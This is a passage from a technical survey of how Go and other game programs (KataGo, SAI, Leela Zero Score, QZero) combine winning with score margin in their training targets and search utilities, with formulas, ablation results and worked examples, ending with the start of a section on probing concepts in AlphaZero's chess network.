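*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) gives some newer evidence from Go on a 9 by 9 board, using a training method that starts some self-play games from the positions it selects as most worth exploring. Early in training, the method mostly chose positions 20 to 39 moves into the game, which is the middle on that board. As the program improved, the choice shifted towards the opening. This fits a backward spread, but part of the shift occurs because stronger programs reach the middle of the game in fewer moves. The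 selected positions also show where practice seemed most useful, which is not quite the same as what the program had already learned.

### One objective in every run

AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero all learned only from the result of the game, but they also shared a convolutional network, tree search and training by self-play. Any of these could explain their trouble with ladders. Without a similar program trained on points, these studies cannot show whether using the result alone made the programs learn ladders later or captures earlier. Comparing the programs with human beginners does not answer this either, because beginners differ from them in almost every other way, including having a teacher.

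Tian and colleagues changed other parts of their program. They tried different search settings. They also compared AlphaGo Zero's training procedure with AlphaZero's, using small networks trained for 12 hours each, and the network trained by AlphaZero's procedure won 100 games to 0. None of these experiments replaced the win or loss with anything else.

They came closest by mistake, in a run where they had divided the weight of the policy term in the loss by 362. The network learned to predict the winner much faster than it learned to copy the search's moves, and it reached roughly the level of a strong amateur and then hardly improved. The policy term evidently matters a great deal for progress beyond that level, and it trains the network on the search's choice of moves, which reflects the result of the game only indirectly. However, the value network in that run was still trained to predict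 the winner, and the researchers did not report how the program handled ladders or in what order it learned the stages of the game.

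## KataGo's score targets and score utility, from 2019

KataGo departs from the outcome-only objective in two ways. Its network learns to predict which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game and what the final score margin will be, and its search favors larger wins and smaller losses. Without the second change, it would still give away points when ahead.

In most other respects, KataGo learns the way AlphaGo Zero did. Wu published the design in March 2019 and revised the paper in 2020, changing a few settings and experiments.

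### Predicting the final board

To AlphaGo Zero's two training targets, the search's move probabilities and the winner, KataGo adds others that it reads off the finished board. For every point *l*, the ownership target *o* is +1 if the player to move ends up holding the point, −1 if the opponent does, and 0 in the rare case that neither does. The network's prediction *ô* lies between −1 and 1, so (1 + *ô*)/2 works as a probability. The extra term in the loss is

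$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\left[\frac{1+o_l}{2}\log\frac{1+\hat o_l}{2}+\frac{1-o_l}{2}\log\frac{1-\hat o_l}{2}\right]$$

where *b* is the width of the board. Dividing by *b*² turns the sum into an average over the points. Ownership as a whole therefore has a weight of 1.5, which is also the weight Wu gives to predicting the winner.

Suppose the network is 90% sure that the player to move will keep a group covering 20 points, but the opponent captures it. Each of those points adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the sum, while a point predicted correctly with 90% confidence adds only about 0.1. Most of the error comes from the captured group, so training changes the network's judgement of that group most.

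The network also gives a probability to each of 842 possible final margins, from −420.5 to +420.5 points. Two more terms train this distribution:

$$-0.02\sum_x p(x)\log\hat p(x)\;+\;0.02\sum_x\Big(\sum_{y<x}\big[p(y)-\hat p(y)\big]\Big)^2$$

Here *p*(*x*) is 1 for the actual margin and 0 for all others. The first term depends only on the probability the network gave to the exact margin, so it treats a small miss the same as a large one. The second term compares running totals, so it is larger for larger misses. If the network puts all its probability on a margin 2 points from the true one, the second sum is 2, and if the margin is 40 points off, the sum is 40.

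Two more outputs give the distribution's mean and standard deviation, and the search uses only these. In one of Wu's example positions, White wins about 65% of the time and the mean margin is about 6 points in White's favour.

### Finding out why a game was lost

Wu found it a little surprising that these targets help for so long, since any network past beginner level must already have discovered that whoever controls more of the board wins. He suggests, as an intuition without formal evidence, that the targets help the network assign credit and blame.

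Suppose a program loses because it wrongly predicted that a group would survive. If the only label is "lost", the network may need many similar games to learn which of the position's many features was responsible. The ownership labels mark the stones that it had wrongly predicted to survive. These labels remain useful well beyond the beginner stage, because strong players' games also depend on whether a group lives.

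All the positions in a game share one final board, and the points of a group mostly live or die together, so the 361 points are not independent samples. Wu counts ownership and score, like the result, as giving only one new sample per game. To finish many more games with the same computing power, KataGo searches a random three quarters of its moves with only 100 playouts instead of 600, at least early in training. It records only the moves with a full search.

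The developers of another program, CGI, had already added ownership and score targets to a network that learned from existing games. The targets made CGI's prediction of the winner more accurate and the program slightly stronger. KataGo gained much more from them in self-play, where the network starts with no good games to learn from.

### What the targets were worth

To measure each component's effect, Wu ran ablations, which are training runs that leave one component out. The run without the ownership and score targets reached an Elo of 1139, against 1329 for the full program. A gap of 190 points means the full program would win about three games in four. Wu estimated that training to the same strength without these targets would take 1.65 times as long.

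Elo counts only wins, so these targets made the program better at winning, even though they consist of points. But the Elo figure probably also includes the effect of the search's reward for larger margins. The search calculates that reward from the predicted score, so a program that cannot predict the score cannot use it. In the first version of the paper, Wu said that his run without these targets had lost the reward too.

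That first version also included a run that kept the predictions and removed only the reward, and it learned more slowly than the full program. Both changes therefore seem to help, although the paper gives no figure for the reward alone. The runs were short, and in 2019 they reached about the level of an expert amateur. Wu warned that the extra targets might use up part of the network's capacity and make it somewhat weaker late in a longer run, but he had not tested this.

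### Ladders as an input

In the 2019 design, Wu gives KataGo's network 22 maps of the board, four of which concern ladders. Three mark stones that a ladder will catch, or is one move away from catching, at the current turn and at each of the two turns before it. The fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder. Other maps show liberties and areas that are permanently safe, meaning the opponent could not take them even with unlimited moves in a row.

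Removing all the Go-specific inputs made training take 1.55 times as long, a slightly smaller slowdown than removing the ownership and score targets caused. Because the inputs for liberties and safe areas were removed along with those for ladders, the result does not show how much extra training is needed to learn ladders alone. In the 2019 version of the experiment, Wu also took out some shortcuts that end finished games sooner. He noted that the loss was large but much smaller than KataGo's overall advantage over Leela Zero, which he estimated at a factor of about five in computation near professional strength.

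KataGo's ladder inputs complicate the question of learning order. KataGo trains on points as well as wins, and it handled a ladder that a late Leela Zero network had failed to read. But the network receives information about ladders as an input, so its skill at ladders cannot show that training on points made them easier to learn.

### Adding points to the utility

The second change is to what the search maximises. For a final margin *x*, positive for a win, Wu defines

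$$u_{\text{win}}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x),\qquad u_{\text{score}}(x)=c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

and the search maximises the expected sum of the two. The constant *c* sets how much points matter. It was 0.5 at the start of KataGo's main run and 0.4 later. The centre *x*₀ is the margin that the network expects in the current position, and the program resets it at the start of every search.

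A certain win and a certain loss differ by 2 units of *u*_win, so one percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02. On a 19 by 19 board with *c* = 0.5, and ignoring uncertainty about the score, extra points convert to win probability as follows.

| Points above *x*₀ | Added utility | Equivalent win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.08 | 4 percentage points |
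| 20 | 0.26 | 13 percentage points |
| 50 | 0.38 | 19 percentage points |

The curve flattens as the margin grows, and the fifty-first extra point adds only about an eighth as much as the first. A one-in-ten chance of 50 extra points is therefore worth about 0.04, while five certain points are worth 0.08, although both average five points. This keeps the search from favoring large but unlikely gains, a problem in programs that simply averaged the margin of random playouts. The score term also stays between −0.5 and +0.5, so the total is above 0.5 for any win and below −0.5 for any loss.

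Without recentring, the flattening of the curve would bring back slack moves in one-sided games. If *x*₀ stayed at zero and White led by 60 points, two more points would add only about 0.003 to the utility, which is less than the errors in the network's estimates. With *x*₀ at 60, the same two points add 0.033. Recentring keeps the steep part of the curve at the expected score, whatever that score is.

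The predicted score is usually uncertain, so the search averages the curve over a normal distribution with the predicted mean and standard deviation, using a precomputed table. Averaging makes points less valuable when the score is uncertain. If the standard deviation is 19 points, an extra point near the centre of the curve is worth about two thirds of its value in a settled position. In the last stage of the game, where AlphaGo's slack moves were clearest, the standard deviation is small and points count almost fully.

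The invented endgame used earlier to explain AlphaGo's slack moves shows the effect. White leads by 8.5 points and has three winning moves, and the network overrates move B by 0.01. The table adds KataGo's score term, with *c* = 0.5 and *x*₀ = 8.5, and keeps the same search formula and policy probabilities.

| Move | Lead afterwards | Visits, wins only | Utility with score term | Visits with score term |
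|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 644 | 0.980 | 1,144 |
| B | 6.5 | 742 | 0.957 | 378 |
| C | 4.5 | 214 | 0.914 | 78 |

With the score term, the two points outweigh the error about three times over, and the search plays A instead of B.

### Decided games

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which resigned hopeless games, KataGo plays every training game to the end, because its training uses the final score and the owner of each point. To save time, it uses fewer playouts once both sides' estimates have given the same player less than a 5% chance of winning for five turns in a row, and the number falls further as that chance approaches zero. Positions from this phase also count for less in training, down to a tenth of the normal weight.

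Under an outcome-only objective, positions in decided games would teach the policy network very little. The search's visits would roughly follow the policy network's own probabilities, so training on them would only teach the network to reproduce its existing predictions. With the score term, the search favors moves that lead to a better score. Wu argues that a move that keeps points in a decided game would very likely be good in a close one too, so the policy network learns endgame technique from decided games.

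He had some evidence for this. In the run without the score term, the *entropy* of the search's move probabilities (how evenly they spread over the moves) was significantly higher throughout the training of the smallest network. He had also expected the score term to make the ownership targets cleaner. A program that ignores points may lose a territory that one easy move would have saved, and the network then learns from the finished board that such territories are unsafe. The data on this effect were less clear.

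Wu's remaining reason was the human user. People want to study the best moves even when the winner is no longer in doubt.

### A different aim

The shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell add up to zero over a finished game, so they don't change the best way of playing. KataGo's score term adds more utility for a win by ten points than for a win by one, and nothing later cancels the difference, so the term can change which move is best.

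The earlier choice was between a certain half-point win and a risky move that wins by 20½ points nine times in ten and otherwise loses by 9½. If *x*₀ is half a point and *c* = 0.5, the safe move has a utility of 1.000 and the risky one 1.017, so KataGo gives up a certain win for a 90% chance of a bigger one. With the same *x*₀ and *c* = 0.4, the risky move has a utility of only 0.974, so KataGo chooses the safe one. The choice changes at about *c* = 0.46.

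Over KataGo's first main run, Wu lowered *c* from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.3. In that version's test matches against Leela Zero, where only wins counted, he used 0.25. In the forum thread *Score mean versus probability*, a member called dfan explained why such a bonus is hard to set. If it is too small, it gets lost in the noise, and if it is too big, the program takes needless risks. dfan's example was a program that risks losing by half a point to win by 1.5 points instead of 0.5. At *c* = 0.5, an extra point is worth 0.8 percentage points of win probability, so KataGo would try for the point only if doing so lowered its win probability by less than that.

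If a move gains five points, it adds 0.08 to the utility in that search, but the next search is recentred on the new expected score, so the gain no longer counts. KataGo therefore maximises a slightly different quantity in each search rather than one fixed quantity over a whole game, though winning always has most of the weight.

The score term affects the network's training only indirectly, through the moves that KataGo chooses in self-play and the visit counts that the policy network learns to match. The output that predicts the winner still trains on who won, and the outputs for ownership and score train on the final board.

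### The score on the screen

Users could now see an estimated score as well as a win probability, and many preferred the score. Gomoto turned the win probability off when studying, because a two-point mistake changes it by very different amounts in the opening and in the endgame. xela cautioned that the average score can look good in a game the player is losing, such as when a big group will probably live and the player wins by 50 points if it dies but loses by 2 if it lives. If the chance of killing the group is one in ten, the average is a lead of 3.2 points. Wu agreed that users should take care in such positions.

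A month later, emerus (2019), in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, complained that weaker players mistook the displayed number for a count of points. The main evidence was a pass in the opening. If a fair komi is about 7 points, a player who passes on the first move in effect changes from Black to White without receiving komi, which should cost about 14 points, but KataGo showed a loss of 19 or 20. Another member, jlt, confirmed the 14-point figure by experiment. KataGo rated a position almost even with a komi of 7, and rated it almost even again after Black passed and jlt reset the komi to −7.

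The number on the screen was the average final margin in KataGo's games against itself. Wu explained in the same thread why this exaggerates mistakes. Suppose a player is slightly behind. Move X leads to a simple endgame and a certain loss by 4 points. Move Y is complicated, wins a few games narrowly and loses most of the others heavily, for an average loss of 20 points. KataGo plays Y because Y has some chance of winning. The display then shows the player 20 points behind, although 4 extra points would make the game even. The 4-point mistake that put the player behind therefore looks like a 20-point mistake.

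The pass in the opening worked the same way. The network predicted that the player who was behind would later give up about 6 points on average, probably in middle-game fighting, in return for better winning chances. So KataGo gives up quite a few points when it is losing, even with a utility that rewards them.

Wu proposed a new target, the number of points that would make the game fair. Adding a point of komi changes this number by exactly one, which is not true of the average margin. He expected the extra training to reduce the efficiency of self-play by several percent. KataGo 1.3, released in January 2020, showed this number, the *lead*, by default. KataGo's release notes *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)* describe a fix five days later for the new estimate, which sometimes stuck at around 70 points when the true lead was larger.

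The lead is still not a perfect count. If the search chooses a gamble that loses points in the next few moves, the displayed lead includes that loss. In a later post, Wu said he would keep the old average in the utility because he worried that replacing it might break the mathematics of combining the two terms. The number that users see therefore differs from the one KataGo uses to reward points. The old average was also not stable from one training run to the next, and in his latest test run it underestimated differences instead of exaggerating them.

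### Later settings

KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lists the defaults for play as of 2024. Winning and losing have a weight of 1.0. The score has a *static* part, with a fixed centre and a weight of 0.10, and a *dynamic* part, which recentres and has a weight of 0.30. The two weights add up to 0.40, the paper's later value of *c*. With these weights, KataGo would also turn down the risky move in the example above.

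The dynamic part now has a scale of 0.75, which makes the curve steeper, as if the board were three quarters as wide. A score five points above the centre then adds about 0.06 to the utility, equivalent to 3 percentage points of win probability. The centre has also moved a fifth of the way from the expected score towards zero, up to a limit.

If White expects to win by 30 points, the centre is at 24, and White is already where the curve bends. Gaining six more points would add about 0.058 to the utility, and losing six would subtract about 0.076. The shift therefore makes the program a little cautious when ahead and a little more willing to gamble when behind.

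KataGo handles handicap games separately, adjusting its estimates as if it were stronger or weaker than its opponent, depending on who received the stones. According to the March 2020 release notes, this should make it play more solidly as Black with handicap stones. KataGo makes this adjustment by default only when it is playing, so that people who use it to analyse games still get unbiased estimates.

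### The slack that remains

In the thread on score and probability, Bill Spight doubted that the top programs of 2019 could solve every problem in *Mathematical Go*, a book on endgames by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, even with the komi adjusted. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested a much later and stronger version of KataGo on 22 of the book's problems. In each problem, White plays first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so losing a single point loses the game. They compared KataGo's moves with those of a program that solves such endgames exactly by splitting the board into independent regions.

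A strong KataGo network found a correct move in 58% of the problems without any search and in 74% with 100 playouts. Increasing the search further, up to 102,400 playouts, improved the results at first and then made them worse. In one problem, KataGo estimated that every move had less than a 40% chance of winning, and with more than 25,600 playouts it used almost all of them on a losing move.

The failures come from errors in judgement, and a reward for points cannot prevent them if the program misjudges where the points are. Another result from the same experiments more closely resembles AlphaGo's slack moves. Husna and Müller collected 470 easier positions in which one move is locally the largest on the board. With 100 playouts, the strong network found a move that kept the best possible result in 97.6% of the positions in one set and all of those in the other, but it chose the largest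 move in only 85% and 74%, respectively.

Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo prioritizes finding any winning move over small differences in the size of moves. The score term is unlikely to change this, because it rewards the final margin and so gives no reason to prefer the larger of two moves that lead to the same margin against perfect replies. Spight's example from AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol was such a case, a smaller move that may not have lost any points. A person would still play the larger move, if only because the opponent might make a mistake.

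These positions are composed puzzles, some with several regions of nearly equal value, and ordinary games seldom require such precision. The experiments also used KataGo only with its score term switched on. Wu's ablations measured strength and how evenly the search spread its visits, so neither study measured how many points per game the score term saves.

KataGo also played out the easier positions against the exact solver, with 500 playouts per move. It kept the win in all the games from one set and in 90.8% of those from the other. Most of its mistakes were in endgames with long corridors of similar value, where its network often preferred a simple capture that was worth slightly less.

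## Programs trained on the score itself, 2018 to 2026

KataGo keeps the real komi and adds a reward for points. SAI, which Morandin and colleagues began in 2018 by modifying Leela Zero, has no such reward. Its search maximises only the chance of winning, but it can calculate that chance for a komi other than the real one. Baudiš's dynamic komi did this by rescoring random playouts. SAI has no random playouts, so its network has to learn how the chance of winning changes with the komi.

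### Two numbers from wins and losses

For each position, SAI's network estimates two numbers, α and β. They fix the S-shaped win-rate curve, with the komi and *x* extra points for the player to move added to the lead:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+k+x)}}$$

Here α is the expected lead on the board before komi, and *k* is the komi from that player's side, positive for White and negative for Black. β measures how certain the lead is. Morandin and colleagues put its highest useful value at about 10, for the end of a game, when one point decides the result. On a full-size board, the lowest useful value is about 0.01, for the start of a game between very weak players.

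SAI trains on wins and losses, not on the final margin. Its loss function compares each game's result with the value of the curve at that game's komi. Results at a single komi cannot determine both the lead and β. If a player wins 73% of games from some position, the lead could be 1 point with β = 1, or 10 points with β = 0.1. Changing the komi by five points against the player distinguishes the two cases, because the chance of winning falls to 2% in the first and only to 62% in the second.

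The network therefore needs results from similar positions at different komi. Morandin and colleagues obtained them by *branching*. Each position in a self-play game has a 2% chance of starting a new game, with the komi reset so that the network rates the position as even. If Black leads by 20 points on the board, for example, the new game has a komi of about 20. Black can then no longer give points away without risking the game, although its lead on the board is unchanged.

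An earlier program scored each finished game under many different komi and trained 41 win rates on it, one for every bonus from −20 to 20 points. Morandin and colleagues objected that a single game gives no information about β. The method also relies on both players fighting for every point, which players who care only about winning don't do.

Morandin and colleagues first tested SAI on a 7 by 7 board, where the fair komi is 9 points. The trained networks estimated Black's lead on the empty board at about 9, and near the end of a game their estimates were typically within half a point of the true margin. The researchers could not get this result without branching. They then trained SAI twice on a 9 by 9 board, using two ordinary PCs. The first run took about 1.5 million games. Both runs put the fair komi at 7 points, although their final networks preferred different opening moves.

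### Moving the komi to where points count

When *x* = 0, SAI maximises its ordinary win probability, which, like AlphaGo's, barely changes with the score when one side is far ahead. With a 23-point lead and β = 0.2, losing a point lowers the chance of winning by only about 0.2 percentage points.

SAI can instead average the curve over a range of bonuses between the real komi and the one that would make the game even. Two settings, λ and μ, fix the ends of the range, with 0 standing for the real komi and 1 for an even game. In the example, with λ = 1 and μ = 0, the average runs over every handicap from 0 to 23 points, and losing one point of score lowers it by about 2.2 percentage points. With λ = μ = 1, the search treats the game as even, and the same loss lowers the win probability by 5 percentage points. An error in the network's estimate is much less likely to obscure a difference of that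 size.

The search fixes the range before it looks ahead. If it chose a new range at every position, a player who blundered and became the weaker side would receive a bonus, which would partly hide the blunder. With a fixed range, a blunder by the player who is ahead lowers the evaluation more than it would lower the plain win probability.

Morandin and colleagues mostly kept both settings at or near zero during self-play, because high values weakened the program. SAI therefore learned largely by playing for ordinary wins, with some games at unusual komi. They added the preference for a larger margin afterwards.

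### What the extra points cost

To measure the effect, they had three strong 9 by 9 networks each play 400 games per setting. The opponents were an unshifted copy of the same network and some weaker networks. The weakest, shown in the last two columns, was stronger than a strong amateur but weaker than a professional.

| Setting | Wins as Black against itself | Wins as White against itself | Wins as White against the weakest network | Average margin in those wins |
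|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 30% | 69% | 97% | 7.5 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 12% | 57% | 97% | 16.6 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0, only when the win rate is above 50% | 29% | 61% | 96% | 23.5 |
| λ = μ = 1 | 0.5% | 44% | 81% | 31.2 |

SAI more than doubled its margin against the weak network while winning almost as many games, but the same setting made it lose many more games against an equal opponent, especially as Black. The real komi in these games was 7.5, half a point above SAI's estimate of fair komi, so Black started slightly behind. Under a full shift, the search values a half-point loss as an even result, so Black has little reason to take the risks that could turn it into a win.

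Shifting only when SAI was ahead removed nearly all of Black's losses in strength, so those losses came mainly from how SAI played when behind. White's results are less clear. The standard deviation between the three networks was about 14 percentage points in several settings, so a change from 57% to 61% means little.

A shift could also help the side at a disadvantage, since it might keep a program playing solidly until its opponent made a mistake. Morandin and colleagues tested this in games where the weakest network started with two stones on the board and White received 6.5 points of komi. A moderate shift, λ = 0.5, raised the win rate of two strong networks from under 5% to 12.0% and 22.5%. It had no noticeable effect on the third, and the results at other handicaps were inconsistent.

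### Games against people

In May 2019 SAI won all three games of a 9 by 9 match against Hayashi Kozo, a Japanese professional. It then played five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur whose European rating was close to Fan Hui's. After each SAI win, the players shifted the komi two more points in Oh's favor.

| Game | SAI's colour | Points taken from SAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 0 | SAI won by 2.5 points |
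| 2 | White | 2 | Oh resigned |
| 3 | White | 4 | Oh resigned |
| 4 | White | 6 | SAI resigned |
| 5 | Black | 6 | SAI won by 1.5 points |

SAI played slackly in the first game, winning by only 2.5 points, though it went on to win while giving Oh four points and then six. It played both matches with no shift because the researchers' main aim was to win. Their analysis suggests that it began to play suboptimal moves at around move 20 of the first game against Oh, and after move 27 of the first game against Hayashi. SAI's network could estimate the margin in these games, but its search did not use the estimate.

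In July 2019 the same researchers compared SAI with Leela Zero in a blind test. A very strong Leela Zero network, playing White, won all 200 games against SAI's weakest network. SAI's strongest network, using λ = 1 and μ = 0, won 194 of 200. The researchers drew 20 wins at random from each set, shuffled them and removed the names. Two strong amateurs estimated the final scores and noted whether the winner had played suboptimal moves.

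No slack moves were found in 18 of SAI's 20 wins and 11 of Leela Zero's. If the programs were equally prone to slack moves, the chance of a difference this large would be about 1.3%. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3.

This is the most direct measurement of slack moves in any of these studies, but it counts the games that contain them rather than the moves themselves. The judges were weaker than the winners and may have missed some. The test also did not include SAI without the shift, so branching and a differently trained network may account for part of the gap. Still, the shift is plausibly the main cause, because the same SAI networks won by much smaller margins without it in other games.

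### Training on the margin alone

A program could train on the final margin instead of the win probability. In theory this should work. Go has no chance or hidden information, and a positive margin is a win, so a perfect player who always gets the best available score also wins every game that can be won.

Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* that experts believed, as a kind of folklore, that training a program on the score "does not work". They tested this belief with Leela Zero Score, a 9 by 9 version of Leela Zero that learned to predict the margin. Several of them had built SAI, and they used the same training pipeline, which makes this the closest comparison between training on the score and training on win probability.

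Leela Zero Score learned to play properly, but it stopped improving too early. The researchers enlarged its network after 900,000 self-play games, and the next 400,000 games brought no relevant gain. They ended the training at about 1.4 million games, roughly as many as in SAI's first run.

Leela Zero Score got its rating on SAI's scale, where a random player is rated 0, from 207 matches of 20 games. It won 48% of its games against a SAI network rated about 3000. It was weaker than SAI throughout training, and after the first 200,000 games the gap stayed at about 1,500 points. By the Elo formula, the strongest Leela Zero Score would beat the strongest SAI less than once in 5,000 games. Matches of 20 games are too short to check that figure directly, and ratings over such a distance depend on a chain of intermediate opponents, but even a much smaller gap would be decisive.

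Leela Zero Score also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. An analysis found that it played aggressively, overreached in even games and would not sacrifice stones to improve its chances of winning. The experiment was a single run on a small board, so it does not rule out that a better method could successfully train a program on the margin.

### Why uncertainty changes the answer

The later, heavily revised version of Pasqualini and colleagues' paper explains where the theoretical argument fails. A real program does not know the outcome of most positions, so for the program the game behaves as if chance were involved. The more uncertain the position, the more widely the final score can vary. A program that plays to win should avoid this variation when it is ahead and seek it when it is behind.

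Suppose a player can choose between a quiet position and a complicated one. In both, the final margin follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5 points in the quiet position and 15 in the complicated one.

| Expected margin | Chance of winning, quiet | Chance of winning, complicated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points ahead | 73% | 58% |
| 3 points behind | 27% | 42% |

A program that maximises the average margin rates the two positions equally in both rows. One that plays to win raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points by choosing the right position, and it will even give up points to get there. If it is three points behind and must give up two more to reach the complicated position, its chance of winning is still 37%, against 27% in the quiet one. The sacrifices that Leela Zero Score would not make are often of this kind.

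The revised paper reports that a human expert's judgement of moves by AlphaZero-like software supported this account. It also explains why KataGo still gives up points when it is losing, even though its utility function rewards them.

### When the score is only a proxy

The margin decides who wins in Go, but programs for other games have trained on scores that do not decide the winner. In the computer game StarCraft II, players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other's. The game's maker, Blizzard, built in a running score. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes a program that trained on this score against an easy opponent. While raising its score, the program could ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win.

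Against a much harder opponent, however, training on wins and losses alone worked less well than training on a reward that the researchers had designed by hand. A program that rarely wins gets little information from its results, like a beginner who loses every game.

### Ranking the outcomes

The ranking method of Schmidt and colleagues does not require a weight between wins and points, only a rule for which of two outcomes is better. Their program keeps a record of recent self-play games and gives each game a reward of 2*f* − 1, where *f* is the share of recent games that ended worse for the same side. An outcome better than all the others earns nearly 1, and a typical one earns about 0. The same outcome can earn less as the program improves, so the network predicts the outcome itself, and the search converts the prediction into a reward using the latest record.

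Schmidt and colleagues tested the ranking method on a small game in which two chess kings try to pass each other on a board three squares wide and nine long. Faster wins counted as better. Programs trained only on wins and losses had trouble playing perfectly because they kept making moves that preserved the win but delayed it until time ran out. The ranking method started slowly, since at first it had no record to compare with, and then learned to play well. The researchers suggested Go as a natural next test but did not try it.

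A drawback of the method for Go is that it can reward risking a certain win for a small chance of a bigger one. Suppose a player has won 50 of the last 100 games and lost 50, five of them by half a point. A half-point loss ranks above 45 of those games, a half-point win above 50, and a win by 50½ points above 99. The narrow win is therefore 5 places better than the narrow loss, and the big win is 54 places better. If a failed gamble means losing by half a point, the method favors giving up a certain half-point win for any chance above 5/54, or about 9%, of the big win.

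Ranking alone thus puts almost no special value on winning. To fix this, Schmidt and colleagues proposed giving extra reward at the boundary between losses and wins. With a bonus of the size they used in their experiment, the required chance in this example rises to about 52%. But the size of the bonus is another number that somebody has to choose.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gives an example of the opposite effect. A program that learns only from comparisons between results can move towards an action that usually gives the better result, even when another action has a higher average reward.

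### QZero

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, put the margin into the reward of a program that uses no search, even in training. They work at the Chinese games company NetEase. Their program, QZero, has a single network that estimates the value of every possible move, and it picks moves at random, strongly favouring those with high values. It learns by moving the value of each move towards the negative of what the network expects the opponent to achieve next. At the end of the game, the actual reward takes over:

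$$r=\operatorname{sign}(\text{score})\cdot\big(5+2\log_{10}(1+|\text{score}|)\big)$$

A win by half a point earns 5.35, a win by 9½ earns 7.04 and a win by 50½ earns 8.42. Liu and Wang call the second term optional. They added it to encourage active play, because earlier programs did not compete for every point in the endgame as people do.

In three early attempts, the network learned to give every move the same value. Its training error stayed low, and it never recovered. Samuel had foreseen this failure in 1959. Liu and Wang then trained the network directly on the final result in the first stage, using +5 for a win and −5 for a loss regardless of the margin. All three attempts with this change succeeded.

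QZero's preference for extra points is strong in a close game but weak in a one-sided one. In training, the probability of a move is proportional to *e* raised to its value divided by 0.081. If the game is settled and the values are exact, a move that wins by 2½ points is nearly 9,000 times as likely as one that wins by half a point, but a move that wins by 32½ is only about twice as likely as one that wins by 30½. KataGo avoids this weakening by centring its curve on the expected score.

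After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached 5 dan on an online Go platform whose ranks go up to 9 dan. Liu and Wang estimate its rating at 2,000 to 2,100, and it was still improving when they tested it. Without search, the first AlphaGo's network reached 2,200 and AlphaGo Zero's reached 3,055.

QZero's developers did not train a version without the margin term or count slack moves. Their results show that a program can learn to play well with this reward, but not whether the margin term helped the program, slowed it down or affected its endgames.

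### How much certainty each program would give up

One choice makes these objectives easy to compare. A player has a certain win by half a point. Another move wins by a larger margin with probability *p* and otherwise loses by half a point. If *u* is the reward or utility for a given margin, and *M* is the larger margin, the player should gamble when *p* is above

$$p^*=\frac{u(\tfrac12)-u(-\tfrac12)}{u(M)-u(-\tfrac12)}$$

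For a program that counts only wins, the numerator and denominator are equal, so *p*\* is 100%. For one that maximises the average score, with *M* = 50½, *p*\* is 1/51, or about 2%. KataGo's utility, centred on the half-point lead with *c* = 0.5, is 1.000 for the narrow win, 1.384 for the big win and −1.017 for the loss, so its *p*\* is 2.017/2.401, or 84%. With QZero's rewards, *p*\* is 10.70/13.78, or 78%.

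The last column of the table reverses the choice. The player can accept a certain loss by half a point or gamble on winning by half a point, at the risk of losing by 50½ points.

| Objective | Chance needed to risk a half-point win for a win by 2½ | Chance needed to risk it for a win by 50½ | Chance needed to risk a big loss when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 100% | 100% | any chance at all |
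| KataGo, *c* = 0.5 | 98% | 84% | 16% |
| QZero | 94% | 78% | 22% |
| SAI, λ = μ = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average score | 33% | 2% | 98% |

These figures assume the program evaluates all outcomes exactly. SAI's row also assumes a large β, as in a settled position. Under a full shift, a half-point win counts as an even result and anything better as a win, so the size of the larger margin doesn't matter.

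The bottom row matches both faults that the analysis found in Leela Zero Score. A program that would give up a won game for a 3% chance of a landslide will overreach in even games. When it is losing by half a point, it needs a 98% chance of winning before it will risk a heavy defeat, so it will rarely sacrifice anything to turn the game around. The experiment did not test this explanation move by move, but the arithmetic predicts both faults from a single cause.

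QZero's logarithm is steepest near zero, where the game is closest, so it is less cautious than its slow growth at large margins suggests. QZero would accept a 6% risk of losing for two extra points, while KataGo would accept less than 2%. A player who is half a point ahead late in the game faces small choices like this far more often than a chance to win by fifty points.

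## Concepts tracked through training in chess and Hex, from 2021

Silver and colleagues judged what AlphaGo Zero knew at each stage mainly from a few of its games, which support only rough claims. In 2021, a team from DeepMind and Google Brain released a more systematic study of AlphaZero in chess, published in 2022 as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues). They saved copies of its network throughout training and searched the internal activity of each copy for ideas that chess players use. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

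The network had 20 residual blocks and trained entirely by self-play, for a million steps of 4,096 positions each.

### Reading a concept out of the network

In this study, a concept is any function that a programmer can compute from a chess position. One simple concept equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Another scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 concepts themselves and took the rest from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8.

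To test whether a saved network had learned a concept, they fitted a probe:

1. They took positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, removed duplicates and computed the concept's value *c* for each position.
2. They fed the positions to the network and recorded its activity *z* after one particular block.
3. They fitted weights *w* so that a weighted sum of the activity came as close as possible to *c*, using up to 100,000 positions. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability.
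4. They measured how well the probe did on about 30,000 other positions.

Step 3 makes this quantity as small as possible, on average over the positions:

$$\big(g_w(z)-c\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here *g* is the probe's prediction. The second term penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero, so the probe is *sparse* and must predict the concept from a small part of the activity. The network does not change while the probe trains.

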